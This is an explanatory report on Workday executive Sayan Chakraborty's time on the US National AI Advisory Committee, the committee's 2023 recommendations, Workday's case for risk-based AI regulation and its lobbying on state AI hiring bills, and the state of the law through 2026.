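# Sayan Chakraborty on enterprise AI governance and US AI policy

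## Who is Sayan Chakraborty?

Sayan Chakraborty is a software executive who led product and technology at Workday, a Californian company that makes software for large organisations to handle hiring, payroll, staff management and accounting. In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce appointed Chakraborty to the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the president and the White House on AI policy but cannot make rules. Chakraborty left the committee in early 2024, and Workday announced their retirement from the company in February 2025.

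Chakraborty's views are of interest mainly because those two roles overlapped. For most of two years, he was one of the people in charge of building Workday's products while also advising the government on the technology inside them. Hiring was among the first risks that NAIAC (2023) raised in its first annual report. The members wrote that software for attracting and keeping staff can widen opportunity, but can also repeat old discrimination "at unprecedented speed and scale". Any federal rule addressing that risk would apply to companies like Workday. Chakraborty therefore knew firsthand how such software is made, and also worked for a company with a financial stake in the rules.

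The committee had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members served without pay, and the Secretary of Commerce chose them as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. Each one filed a financial disclosure and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist. A member with a financial interest in a matter before the committee had to stay out of the discussion and the vote, unless an exception or a waiver applied. The exceptions were presumably used often, since almost any advice on AI affects the interests of companies that sell it. Chakraborty was not the only member from such a company. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Salesforce, Nvidia and Anthropic, alongside professors, civil-society leaders and the head of a trade-union technology institute.

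### Career

Chakraborty holds bachelor's and master's degrees in aerospace engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They began their career working on interplanetary spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and on early commercial uses of GPS, according to Workday's company biography, *Sayan Chakraborty*. They then spent nearly two decades in leadership posts at technology start-ups, which the biography does not name, before joining Oracle as vice president of software development, where they led teams working on collaboration products.

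In 2013 Chakraborty and Terry Olkin founded GridCraft, a spreadsheet company in Boulder, Colorado, with Chakraborty as chief operating officer. Chakraborty came to Workday when it bought GridCraft in 2015. A year later Workday released the technology as Worksheets, a spreadsheet inside its planning application. Changes to a company's planning data update its Worksheets, and changes to a Worksheet update the planning data. In VentureBeat's *Workday Planning gets Worksheets collaborative spreadsheets based on GridCraft acquisition*, Chakraborty described NOTIFYIF, a function the GridCraft team had written to alert a user when a value crosses a chosen threshold. The article doesn't mention AI. Chakraborty seems to have come to AI through ordinary business software, while helping to run a platform to which Workday was adding machine learning (software that learns patterns from data).

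Chakraborty was senior vice president of tools and technology, and was then promoted to executive vice president of technology and later to executive vice president of product and technology. An earlier version of Workday's *Sayan Chakraborty* lists machine learning among his duties as executive vice president of technology, along with the core software, the data centres and security.

On 27 February 2023, Workday (2023) promoted Chakraborty to co-president, and he remained in charge of product and technology. Robynne Sisco moved from co-president to vice chair. Aneel Bhusri, Workday's co-founder and then co-chief executive, called Chakraborty "a true AI and ML visionary in enterprise software" (ML is machine learning). Such praise is common in promotion announcements, so it is weak evidence. Workday also mentioned Chakraborty's NAIAC seat in its first sentence about his new duties, which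 is more telling. The company evidently regarded a place on a government committee as a credential worth showing to investors and customers. Chakraborty's title later became president, product and technology.

On 25 February 2025, two years after the promotion, Workday (2025) announced that Chakraborty was retiring after a decade at the company and that Gerrit Kazmaier would take over on 10 March. Kazmaier had run the data analytics and business intelligence division at Google Cloud, and before that had spent nearly 11 years at SAP, the German business-software company. Carl Eschenbach, then Workday's chief executive, thanked Chakraborty for being "a driving force for our innovation strategy". Workday did not mention a next job for Chakraborty.

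In February 2026, Workday (2026) announced another leadership change. Bhusri was returning as chief executive in place of Eschenbach, with Kazmaier and Rob Enslin as presidents. The company's current statements about AI therefore come from other people, and it would be a mistake to infer Chakraborty's views from them.

### Dates on the committee

The Commerce Department announced the committee's members, including Chakraborty, on 14 April 2022. The members, chosen from 487 nominations, first met on 4 May. Appointments ran for three years, so a full term would have lasted until April 2025.

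Chakraborty did not serve a full term, and the official documents disagree slightly about when they left. On its website, NAIAC (2025) gave their membership as April 2022 to January 2024. All the other original members on that page have terms running to April 2025, except Frank Pasquale, a law professor, whose term ended in February 2024. But in the record of its meeting on 22 February 2024, NAIAC (2024) still listed Chakraborty on the roll for a vote, marked "Not present". Most likely, whoever took the minutes was using an old list of members. Chakraborty may instead have stopped taking part in January, with the paperwork updated later. Either way, they had left by May, when NAIAC published its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) without them in the list of members.

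January 2024 is the best date available. The committee gave no reason for the departure.

The committee held its twelfth meeting in December 2023 and its thirteenth on 19 January 2024, so Chakraborty's membership covered all of the first annual report and the shorter recommendations that followed in the second half of 2023. He can share credit or blame for that work, but not for the advice the committee adopted later in 2024.

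### What Workday sells, and where AI enters it

Workday rents out online software for human resources, financial management, planning, spending and analytics, so a customer may keep both its staff records and its accounts in Workday's systems. The company reported more than 10,000 customer organisations in February 2023 and more than 11,000 two years later, when it also said its customers included over 60% of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue.

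Over the same two years, Workday changed how it described itself. In 2023 it called itself a provider of "enterprise cloud applications for finance and human resources" with AI at their core. By February 2025 it called itself "the AI platform" for managing people and money. This was partly marketing, but the products were changing too. In its results for the 2025 fiscal year, Workday announced AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for payroll, contracts, financial auditing and policy. It also announced a system for customers to track all the agents they run. The same announcement included Chakraborty's retirement. In October, Hindustan Times' *Everything AI does must have the right guardrails* (2026) reported on the company's further move to "autopilots" that redesign whole workflows, and on its warning against giving agents unchecked authority.

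A simpler example is enough to follow most of the policy argument. Suppose a supermarket chain advertises a job and 800 people apply. Software scores each application against the job description, and a recruiter reads the top fifty. The software only predicted who fits the job, but its prediction worked as a rejection for the other 750 applicants, and perhaps no person looked at their applications. Suppose the chain also uses a tool to flag payroll entries that look like typing errors, and an accountant loses a few minutes when that tool is wrong.

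Both tools are *enterprise AI*, meaning AI included in the software organisations buy to run their own work. The people it affects most are often not the people who bought it. The applicants, for example, did not choose the scoring tool and may not know it exists.

The company that builds such a tool is its *developer*, and the organisation that uses it on people is its *deployer*. Workday is typically the developer and its customers are the deployers, though Workday can also be a deployer when it hires its own staff. Each can cause harm that the other cannot easily see. A developer might train the scoring tool on the records of a firm that rarely hired women, while a deployer might use a sound tool for a job it does not suit, or set the cut-off so high that small differences in score decide the outcome. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI in hiring have to decide which duties each should have.

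*Risk-based regulation* sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The scoring tool would carry heavy obligations and the payroll checker few or none, even if both ran on the same technology. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. The main alternative in the American debate is a *rights-based approach*, which starts from the protections people are owed, whatever a system's assessed risk. For example, an applicant might have a right to know that software had scored them, even if no regulator had classified the software as dangerous.

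The *NIST AI RMF* is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that also staffed NAIAC. The framework explains how organisations can identify and manage the risks of an AI system, from design to everyday use. Its working definition of trustworthy AI is a system that is reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and protective of privacy, with harmful bias managed. Chakraborty took a position on whether voluntary guidance is enough or should become a legal duty for some uses.

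An *impact assessment* is a documented review of whom an AI system could harm, how, and what is done about it. For the scoring tool, it might record how large a gap testers found between the scores of men and women with similar experience, and what the developer changed as a result. The term is broad enough to include an assessment that a company writes for its own files and shows to nobody. Four of Chakraborty's colleagues on the committee wanted more, and in a joint statement in the 2023 report they asked for public-interest assessments "with mechanisms for mitigation and redress of harms". People who favour impact assessments can therefore still disagree about nearly everything that would make one useful to a rejected applicant.

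### The record

Chakraborty's public statements on AI are mostly posts on Workday's blog, Workday-sponsored articles in other publications, and remarks at conferences. Only one signed statement appears in a government document.

Chakraborty's company posts argue for a policy or a way of working while also advertising a product. In *How AI and ML Are Powering the Future of Work*, Chakraborty wrote that Workday had built AI into "the very core of our platform" and that this gave customers a competitive advantage. Executives' posts on company sites usually go through communications staff, so it is hard to separate Chakraborty's opinions from Workday's. The posts are decent evidence of the positions Chakraborty was willing to sign, but poor evidence that the software works as described or that Workday's responsible AI programme, its internal rules for AI, ever stopped a product from shipping.

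The signed statement is in the committee's 2023 report, in a section where members could write for themselves. It is probably the closest the record comes to Chakraborty speaking independently of the company. The statement is three paragraphs long, and Chakraborty uses most of the third to thank NIST staff. It asks for "balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches" that would build trust in AI and leave room for innovation, but it does not name a law or explain what a balanced one would require. Anything more specific is in material that Workday published or paid for.

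The rest of the 2023 report is the committee's work, and its members stated that the text "does not necessarily represent the complete opinion" of any one of them or of their employers. Members who mentioned their seat when speaking in a personal capacity had to add that their views were their own and did not represent those of NAIAC, NIST or the Commerce Department.

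## What did the National AI Advisory Committee recommend, and what was Chakraborty's part?

In a May 2023 report, the committee advised the federal government to adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, use its purchasing power to spread the framework among companies, and spend more on enforcing civil rights law against discriminatory AI. Chakraborty was one of 26 members who presented this advice as a consensus. Chakraborty sat on two of the five working groups behind the report, chaired neither, and signed one short individual statement.

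### How the committee worked

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence law. The Act set up a federal programme of AI research, training and coordination between agencies, and the committee's job was to advise on it. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) lists the 13 subjects Congress assigned, including American competitiveness, progress toward artificial general intelligence, the effect of AI on jobs, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law.

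The Commerce Department appointed 27 people to the committee. One of them, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to take a job in the department, which left 26. They divided into working groups on trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, American leadership and competitiveness, and international cooperation. Each member joined two groups, except the chair, Miriam Vogel, and the vice chair, James Manyika, who belonged to all five.

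The committee lists Chakraborty as an ordinary member of its workforce and international cooperation groups. Trooper Sanders, who ran a nonprofit that helps people claim public benefits, chaired the workforce group. Keith Strier of Nvidia took over from Baird as chair of the international group. The committee rearranged its groups after the first report. Chakraborty had left by April 2024, when the workforce co-chairs were Sanders and Amanda Ballantyne, the trade-union technology director, according to an agenda from NAIAC (2024).

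It is hard to tell who wrote which parts of the committee's reports. Working groups drafted material and the full committee deliberated on it, with outside help. In July 2022, NIST announced a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, for work that included drafting the committee's reports. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected because it thought the members should write their own. The committee also thanked several dozen people for making the report possible, among them Chandler Morse, who led public policy at Workday. A given sentence could have come from a member, a contractor, a civil servant or a member's colleague, so it would be a mistake to read any of the joint text as Chakraborty's own view.

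### The proposals closest to enterprise AI

The report has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Many concern the government's own operations, such as filling vacant White House posts and training civil servants. Fewer would have affected companies that sell business software.

The committee wanted the White House to encourage every federal agency to use the NIST AI RMF or a similar framework. As a first step, it proposed an executive order telling at least three agencies to try the NIST framework and report within a year on the benefits and difficulties. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, or another suitable body would then review the results and look for ways to expand the framework's use.

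This proposal was reasonably cautious, given that the framework was only four months old. The committee could cite a warm reception from industry, civil rights organisations and members of Congress, and early use in places such as California. This is evidence that people found the framework acceptable, but not that organisations using it build less harmful systems, which a pilot might have helped to find out.

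The procurement proposal had more force. The committee suggested that OMB guide agencies to make sure their contractors "have adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework". The framework is voluntary, but a company that wants a government contract has to meet the buyer's terms. A federal department considering the applicant-scoring tool from the supermarket example could ask the developer how it had identified and managed the tool's risks, and buy elsewhere if the answer was poor. Private customers might benefit too, because a developer that sells much the same product to everyone would probably not use a worse process for supermarkets than for the government.

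How much they would benefit depends on how compliance is checked. "A similar framework" is vague, and the committee did not say who would verify that a vendor had done more than write a policy. Elsewhere in the report it asked agencies to require "substantiation of vendor claims about AI", which is a tougher test because it concerns the product. Large vendors can more easily afford to comply because they already employ people to fill in this kind of paperwork. The committee recognised that small and medium-sized organisations rarely do, and proposed a task force that would set up a jointly funded body to give them free methods and training.

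The committee wanted NIST and the State Department to promote the framework abroad through translations, workshops and technical help for foreign governments. It argued that governments were increasingly regulating AI by risk, so a shared method of managing risk would make their rules easier to reconcile. It added that this would help American companies comply with future regulations in other markets. The obvious example of such regulation was the European Union's AI Act, which was unfinished at the time.

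This passage is about as close as the joint text comes to endorsing risk-based regulation, and it covers the subject of a working group that included Chakraborty. But the group also included Ballantyne and the law professor Frank Pasquale, who both signed the statement asking for a rights-based approach, so membership is poor evidence of who wanted the passage.

The civil rights proposal addressed the difficulty of showing that a hiring tool discriminated against someone. American law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not software is involved. But a rejected applicant usually cannot see the data behind a score, or how scores differ between groups. Government lawyers face the same problem, because a court will expect them to show that discrimination plausibly occurred, and the companies hold the best evidence.

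The committee proposed at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, mainly for its Civil Rights Division. At the time, the department's programme for civil rights and AI listed one attorney, and the department had asked for 24 full-time staff, including 15 attorneys. The committee also suggested examining whether wider use of *civil investigative demands*, orders that let an agency obtain documents during an investigation, would help, but it did not recommend granting the power. The Justice Department already had this power for antitrust and for fraud against the government.

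The committee's own appendix shows that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, could already issue subpoenas in cases involving race, sex or disability. For hiring, then, the agency probably needed staff who could make sense of a scoring model once they had obtained it more than it needed new powers.

The workforce chapter, which matches the subject of Chakraborty's other group, covers labour-market statistics, AI training for civil servants, recruitment of technologists into government and immigration rules for skilled workers. The discussion of biased hiring software is in the chapter on trustworthy AI. Chakraborty's company sold hiring software, but on paper he was not in the trustworthy AI group, the one most concerned with regulating it. The committee did not explain how it assigned people to groups.

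### Chakraborty's statement and the rights-based statement

Ten of the 26 members signed personal statements in the report, six individually and four together. Chakraborty's begins with the benefits of AI tools, which can help workers and employers respond to economic change, extend what people can do and cut "low-value effort". Chakraborty acknowledges that the same tools could have "unintended and negative consequences", and therefore asks for "balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches", citing American competitiveness as one reason. Chakraborty adds that policy "must keep pace" because the technology is changing so quickly.

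The phrase "risk-based" does not appear. Christina Montgomery of IBM did use it, saying in her own statement that her company supports a risk-based approach to regulation. Chakraborty's argument for regulating by risk has to come from other sources.

Ballantyne and Pasquale wrote the joint statement with Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, and Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of a company called Vera. Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, which republished the statement, makes clear that they wrote as individuals. They welcomed many of the report's recommendations but thought it lacked a foundation. They had wanted the committee to base its work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding set of principles that the White House science office published in October 2022. The report cites the Blueprint, but the four called this "insufficient".

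They also wanted Congress to pass legislation, starting with data privacy. They wrote that the country then needed systems of accountability, including public-interest audits and impact assessments. They asked for new protections for workers who are hired, fired, monitored and managed by algorithms, especially in low-paid and insecure jobs. They wanted the committee to debate more in public and show its internal disagreements. CAIDP had similar complaints about openness. It said the committee received only four written comments for its October 2022 meeting and posted them after CAIDP wrote to complain.

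The two statements differ most clearly on what should happen when protecting people conflicts with commercial interests. The four members wanted the United States to put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns", while Chakraborty wanted a balance. If Congress considered a law giving every applicant rejected by software the right to a review by a person, the supermarket job could require up to 750 reviews for a single vacancy. Someone who shared the four members' priorities would start with what the applicant is owed and then ask how to make it workable. Someone looking for balance might conclude that 750 reviews cost too much, and limit the right to jobs or tools where mistakes do the most damage. Chakraborty's statement does not say how to strike the balance, so it is impossible to know what position Chakraborty would have taken on such a law.

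The statements also differ on who should act. Chakraborty asked "stakeholders" to come together, while the four named Congress. Chakraborty mostly describes workers as people who use AI tools, while the joint statement mostly describes them as people on whom employers use those tools. Both descriptions are accurate for enterprise AI, and both can apply to the same worker.

Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Chakraborty asked for "regulatory approaches" and said nothing against legislation. A law requiring impact assessments for hiring tools could fit both statements, if the four were satisfied with who carried out the assessments and who could read them. The joint report combines both outlooks. In their opening letter, Vogel and Manyika wrote that AI governance must begin with a system's risks and benefits in a particular use. The committee's core beliefs, which all 26 members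 presented as their consensus, include a duty for organisations to give people notice of automated decisions and some form of recourse, such as a human who can step in. That duty is a stronger commitment to the rejected applicant than anything in Chakraborty's own three paragraphs.

### Rights and existential risk in late 2023

After their dissenting statement, the four formed a working group. In September 2023, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining the framework that most of the committee favoured with the protections the four wanted. The document carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the full committee, but in October the committee issued a recommendation with the same title. NAIAC later summarised the recommendation as advising agencies to make sure that nobody can use AI to violate civil rights,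 define what algorithmic discrimination means in their own fields, and acquire the technical skill to enforce the law against it.

The two sides had found something they could both support, at least for government agencies. The NIST AI RMF offers a procedure for managing risk, and civil rights law can set limits on the result. Chakraborty was still a member that October, but it is unknown whether or how they voted on the recommendation.

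The same caution applies to the committee's statement that month on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), the committee wrote that arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", nor crowd out discussion of its benefits. The committee's entire position is two sentences long. It concerns priorities and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

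The committee did consider the subject. In August it heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and in October it also published findings on future risks, including catastrophic ones. Chakraborty was on the committee when it issued the statement and remained a member until January 2024, but the statement lists no members or votes. The committee sometimes published votes by name, and NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) list them for four decisions in February 2024. Without a similar record for October 2023, nobody can fairly cite the statement as Chakraborty's opinion on existential risk.

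### What became of the recommendations

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. The committee was pleased, and in NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) said that it "strongly supports" the order. The following May, NAIAC went through its first report and matched nine items to parts of the order. These are the ones that matter most here:

| What the committee or its members had proposed | What the committee matched it to |
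|---|---|
| A senior AI official in each agency | A chief AI officer in each agency |
| A council to coordinate technology policy | A White House AI Council |
| A pilot of the NIST AI RMF in at least three agencies | Instructions to several agencies to adopt the framework |
| The four members' call for a rights-based approach | Commitments on civil rights and workers' rights |

The committee claimed no match for Chakraborty's statement, which had made no request specific enough to match. It also claimed none for the proposals to add civil rights funding and to require contractors to adopt a risk framework. The contractor requirement was the proposal most likely to change how a company such as Workday did business.

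Even a close match doesn't show that the committee caused the result, because many of its ideas were already in circulation. The committee had asked the government to carry out a plan for shared research computing that a separate task force published in January 2023, and the order cites that task force by name. Earlier commissions and members of Congress had proposed a technology council, and some agencies already had a senior official for responsible AI. The White House would have come across all of these ideas without NAIAC when drafting an AI order in 2023.

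The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. A month later, in December, the committee recommended that the government implement such an institute inside NIST, and it afterwards noted that the White House had done so.

The committee may still have had some influence. Its members were advising the people who were preparing the order, and a proposal can gain support when 26 people from companies, universities and unions all endorse it. Showing more than that would require drafts that changed after the committee's advice, or an account from an official who relied on it. The committee, which was evaluating its own work, published neither.

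President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but several of the measures outlasted it. In April 2025 OMB replaced the Biden administration's guidance on how agencies use AI, but kept the chief AI officers and the public inventories of AI systems. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems and complete an impact assessment before using them. The pilot for shared research computing also continued. The revocation ended the order's commitments on equity and workers' rights, and in July 2025 the administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST AI RMF.

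Management duties for the government's own AI therefore survived most clearly. The OMB guidance requires a federal agency to assess software before using it to screen job applicants, but doesn't require this of a private employer such as a supermarket.

Congress created the committee by statute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. But its original members' terms ended in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the committee is active in 2026. NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of the committee's publications as of 21 January 2025, has nothing newer than October 2024. Its links lead to copies in the Internet Archive instead of the White House site where the committee used to publish.

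## Why did Chakraborty want AI regulated according to risk?

Chakraborty argued that people have to trust AI before it can do much good, that public policy can help earn that trust, and that the policy should depend on risk and be similar across countries. Chakraborty made these points in scattered remarks between 2022 and about the start of 2024, and rarely explained how one led to another. Workday published a more detailed proposal in June 2023, and its lobbyists took a draft law to state legislators.

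### The argument from trust

Chakraborty made the case for risk-based regulation most fully in *Workday's Vision for AI*, a post on Workday's blog from April 2022, the week after the Commerce Department announced the committee's members. Chakraborty wrote that AI needs "a strong foundation of trust" to have the good effects it is capable of, and that the best way to build it was a mixture of sensible public policy, transparency and investment in technology. The post continues, "We advocate for risk-based, globally-harmonized approaches to AI governance", and gives two examples: the NIST AI RMF, which NIST had not yet finished, and "a thoughtful approach" to the EU's AI Act.

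The "we" in that sentence is Workday, although Chakraborty said in the same post that they were joining the committee in a personal capacity.

Chakraborty later explained why trust was low. "People are afraid of artificial intelligence for some very understandable reasons," they said in an article on a CIO site for business software. The article also reports a Workday survey in which only 29% of business leaders were confident that companies were applying AI ethically. CIO labels the site as sponsored, and the article closes by promoting Workday's products. The article is undated but probably appeared around the end of 2023, since it treats the October 2023 executive order as recent and calls Chakraborty a committee member.

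There is less evidence that Chakraborty connected trust to law. According to Workday's written summary of its video *Q&AI*, Chakraborty discussed regulation as a way to ensure that people use AI ethically and transparently. The video is also undated, but it gives Chakraborty's title as co-president, so it came out no earlier than February 2023. The summary also mentions "clarity and certainty", but as a benefit of cooperation between industry and universities. Chakraborty can fairly be read as believing that clear rules create trust, but only by combining separate statements.

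Chakraborty's reason for wanting rules graded by risk also has to be inferred. In the CIO article, Chakraborty said companies need to understand "how models are going to be used", where the "sharp edges" are, and whether a person is overseeing the result. If the danger depends on the use, a single rule for all AI will be too strict for some tools or too lenient for others. Chakraborty gave no reason for wanting similar rules across countries, although a company that sells the same software in many countries would obviously benefit from them.

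In the same article, Chakraborty said that technology companies had traditionally seen their responsibility as ending on delivery, but "that cannot be the approach here." Chakraborty said vendors had to supply guardrails and auditing capabilities so that customers could see how a tool was being used and adjust it, but did not say whether the law should require vendors to do this.

One problem with the argument is that employers seem willing to buy AI without the rules. In April 2024, a month before Colorado enacted the first broad state law on the subject, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) cited a federal estimate that up to 83% of employers used algorithms to help with hiring. Employers evidently didn't need greater trust to start using AI, though it might lead them to use it for more things.

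The more serious problem with an argument based on adoption is that a vendor can succeed without the trust of job applicants. An employer who distrusts a scoring tool can decline to buy it, but an applicant usually can't decline to be scored. Rules that reassure employers may therefore do little for applicants, and the argument gives no reason to do more for them.

### Workday's detailed version

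Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) is a four-page paper addressed to American policymakers. It doesn't name Chakraborty. Like the 2022 post, it supports risk-based rules, the NIST framework and international cooperation, but there is no evidence that Chakraborty endorsed its other details.

Workday wanted regulation to focus on *consequential decisions*, meaning decisions about a person's access to an essential opportunity. Its examples were hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit, healthcare and housing. It also wanted lawmakers to distinguish tools that replace human judgement in these decisions from tools that inform it. It argued that fully automated tools make more decisions, faster, and without a person's judgement. It praised a California bill, AB 331, for covering only tools that are the "controlling factor" in a decision.

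Workday recommended impact assessments for high-risk tools, which both the developer and the deployer could carry out. It argued that companies already knew how to do these assessments from privacy law, and could start before engineers had agreed on technical standards for AI. It opposed early requirements for outside audits because there were no common criteria to audit against and no binding professional standards for auditors. This was a reasonable point in 2023, although it left companies to assess their own tools until those standards existed.

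Workday also asked the government to require vendors that sell it high-risk tools to use the NIST framework, citing the committee's first annual report. It did not mention that one of its co-presidents had joined in giving that advice a month earlier.

Developers and deployers would each be responsible for what they control. A developer knows how it built a tool but may never see a customer's data or settings. The deployer chooses those settings but can't inspect the tool's design. The paper doesn't list the specific duties or say who would enforce them, though it mentions that existing discrimination law may already apply.

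### Ranking applicants and reading receipts

Suppose the supermarket chain buys two tools from the same vendor. One ranks the 800 applicants for a job, and the other reads photographs of expense receipts and fills in the amounts. Workday still uses nearly this comparison. In the Workday article *Leading with Values in the Age of AI Regulation*, Scott calls a tool that finds errors in expense reports "much lower risk" than one used in hiring. Workday's 2023 principles seem to imply the duties below.

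| | Ranking applicants | Reading receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision consequential? | Yes, because it affects access to a job | No |
| Vendor's duty | Assess the design, including the training data and any gaps in scores between groups, and reduce the risks it finds | None specific to AI |
| Employer's duty | Assess its own use, including the cut-off score and who checks rejected applications | None specific to AI |

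The receipt reader can go from low risk to high risk without any change to its code. If the chain starts dismissing staff whose receipts look suspicious, the software is helping to decide who keeps a job, and the vendor may not know. This is a good argument for regulating uses and for giving the employer duties of its own. It is also a problem for any system that relies on the vendor to assess risks before a sale.

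The ranking tool is harder to classify. The chain can say that a recruiter made the decision, which is true for the fifty applications the recruiter read but probably not for the other 750. Whether the tool is a "controlling factor" depends on which group a regulator looks at, and under Workday's proposal the answer could determine whether the rules apply.

### What a vendor gains from uniform rules

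A company that sells one product everywhere would rather build one set of notices, tests and records than fifty. The saving is large for Workday. In slides for state legislators, Laufer (2024), a Workday policy manager, wrote that the company's platform processed nearly one in four American job applications. (That counts applications passing through the system, whether or not AI scored them.)

Rules can also help a company that is ready for them. In Techzine's *Workday is well prepared for the EU AI Act, who will follow?* (2026), Chandler Morse, Workday's chief lobbyist, described readiness for the EU's AI Act as a competitive advantage. A smaller rival has to spread similar compliance costs over fewer customers.

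None of this makes the proposal wrong. Employers also benefit from consistency, and companies are more likely to change their practices under a rule they can follow. But the value of uniformity depends on the quality of the shared rule. If every state adopts a weak law, applicants lose the chance that one state would have passed a strong one.

### Workday and the state bills

In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that Workday had been promoting a confidential draft law. The draft's central passages closely resembled bills in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's bill, said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked with Workday and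 other technology companies. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. The article discusses Morse and other company representatives but does not mention Chakraborty.

Later research mostly supports the reporting. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) compared Workday's draft with 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They counted a bill as highly similar if it nearly matched at least ten of the draft's sentences. Nine bills met this threshold, including three in 2023, five in 2024 and one in early 2025. Connecticut's bill fell short, but an Oklahoma bill that The Record had missed qualified. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which co-produced the study, criticizes Workday's approach, but anyone with the bills can repeat the comparison.

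Matching text can't show who copied whom. Workday's June 2023 paper credits the "controlling factor" test to AB 331, a California bill, so some of the shared language in Workday's draft may have come from that bill. The legislators' own accounts are better evidence of influence, as is a 2026 Workday podcast in which Morse said that the company regularly drafts bills and that its influence had been "a little bit stronger than I thought it would be". The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, counts more loosely. Its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states and says they do little to protect workers.

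Critics objected most to the "controlling factor" test. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that it "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could say that a person makes the final decision and might then not even have to tell applicants about the tool. In *Regulating Robo-Bosses*, Scherer (2024) blamed similarly weak definitions for the failure of New York City's law on hiring software. Workday's 2023 paper had cited that law with approval for taking a similar approach to human involvement.

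In a 2023 post about Workday's products, Chakraborty wrote that "no decision is fully automated" by the company's AI and that people make the final decisions. If Workday designs and markets its hiring tools this way, a law limited to AI that is a controlling factor in decisions might not cover them. In its reply to The Record, Workday said the distinction matters because an informed person who uses AI's suggestions remains in control and accountable. That argument is persuasive when the person reads the application, but much less so for the 750 applications that nobody opened.

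The next complaint was that the bills let companies assess the tools they build or use, whereas an auditor, Scherer pointed out, is at least supposed to be impartial. Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool", which is true in privacy law, but their use there doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Workday's older argument that outside auditors had no standards to work from has also weakened, because by 2026 the company had paid a third party to certify its AI management system against an international standard. Checking a management system is still different from testing whether a ranking tool discriminates.

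The third dispute was over enforcement. Workday's draft gave workers no right to sue, and critics doubted that state attorneys general had the staff or expertise to police every employer. Workday answered that California's bill would make the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department responsible for compliance. Bedayn and colleagues reported that the company endorsed that bill after legislators removed a right for citizens to sue. Workday argued that judges, many of whom are not technology experts, would apply the rules inconsistently. Sorelle Friedler, who studies AI bias at Haverford College, replied that Americans generally assert their rights by suing. Workday had a direct interest in the dispute because it was already defending a lawsuit over its hiring tools.

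Even so, Workday accepted more regulation than some of its peers. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the same bill, and the Consumer Technology Association bought advertisements against Connecticut's bill. But after further amendments to the California bill, Workday changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the closest match to the approach Chakraborty supported in 2022. It classifies AI by purpose, and its high-risk list covers recruitment, selection, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. That list includes the supermarket's ranking tool but not software that reads receipts to fill in a form. The Act places obligations on both developers, which it calls providers, and deployers.

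Those obligations are not yet in force for hiring tools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU passed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Workday says it supports a "strong, workable" Act and deadlines that come after technical standards are ready.

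Colorado has moved away from Workday's preferred method. Its 2024 law would have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Employers must tell people before using a covered tool in a consequential decision, explain within 30 days what part the tool played in a bad outcome, keep records for at least three years, and in some circumstances offer corrections and a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies may get 60 days to fix a violation, and there is no new right to sue, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

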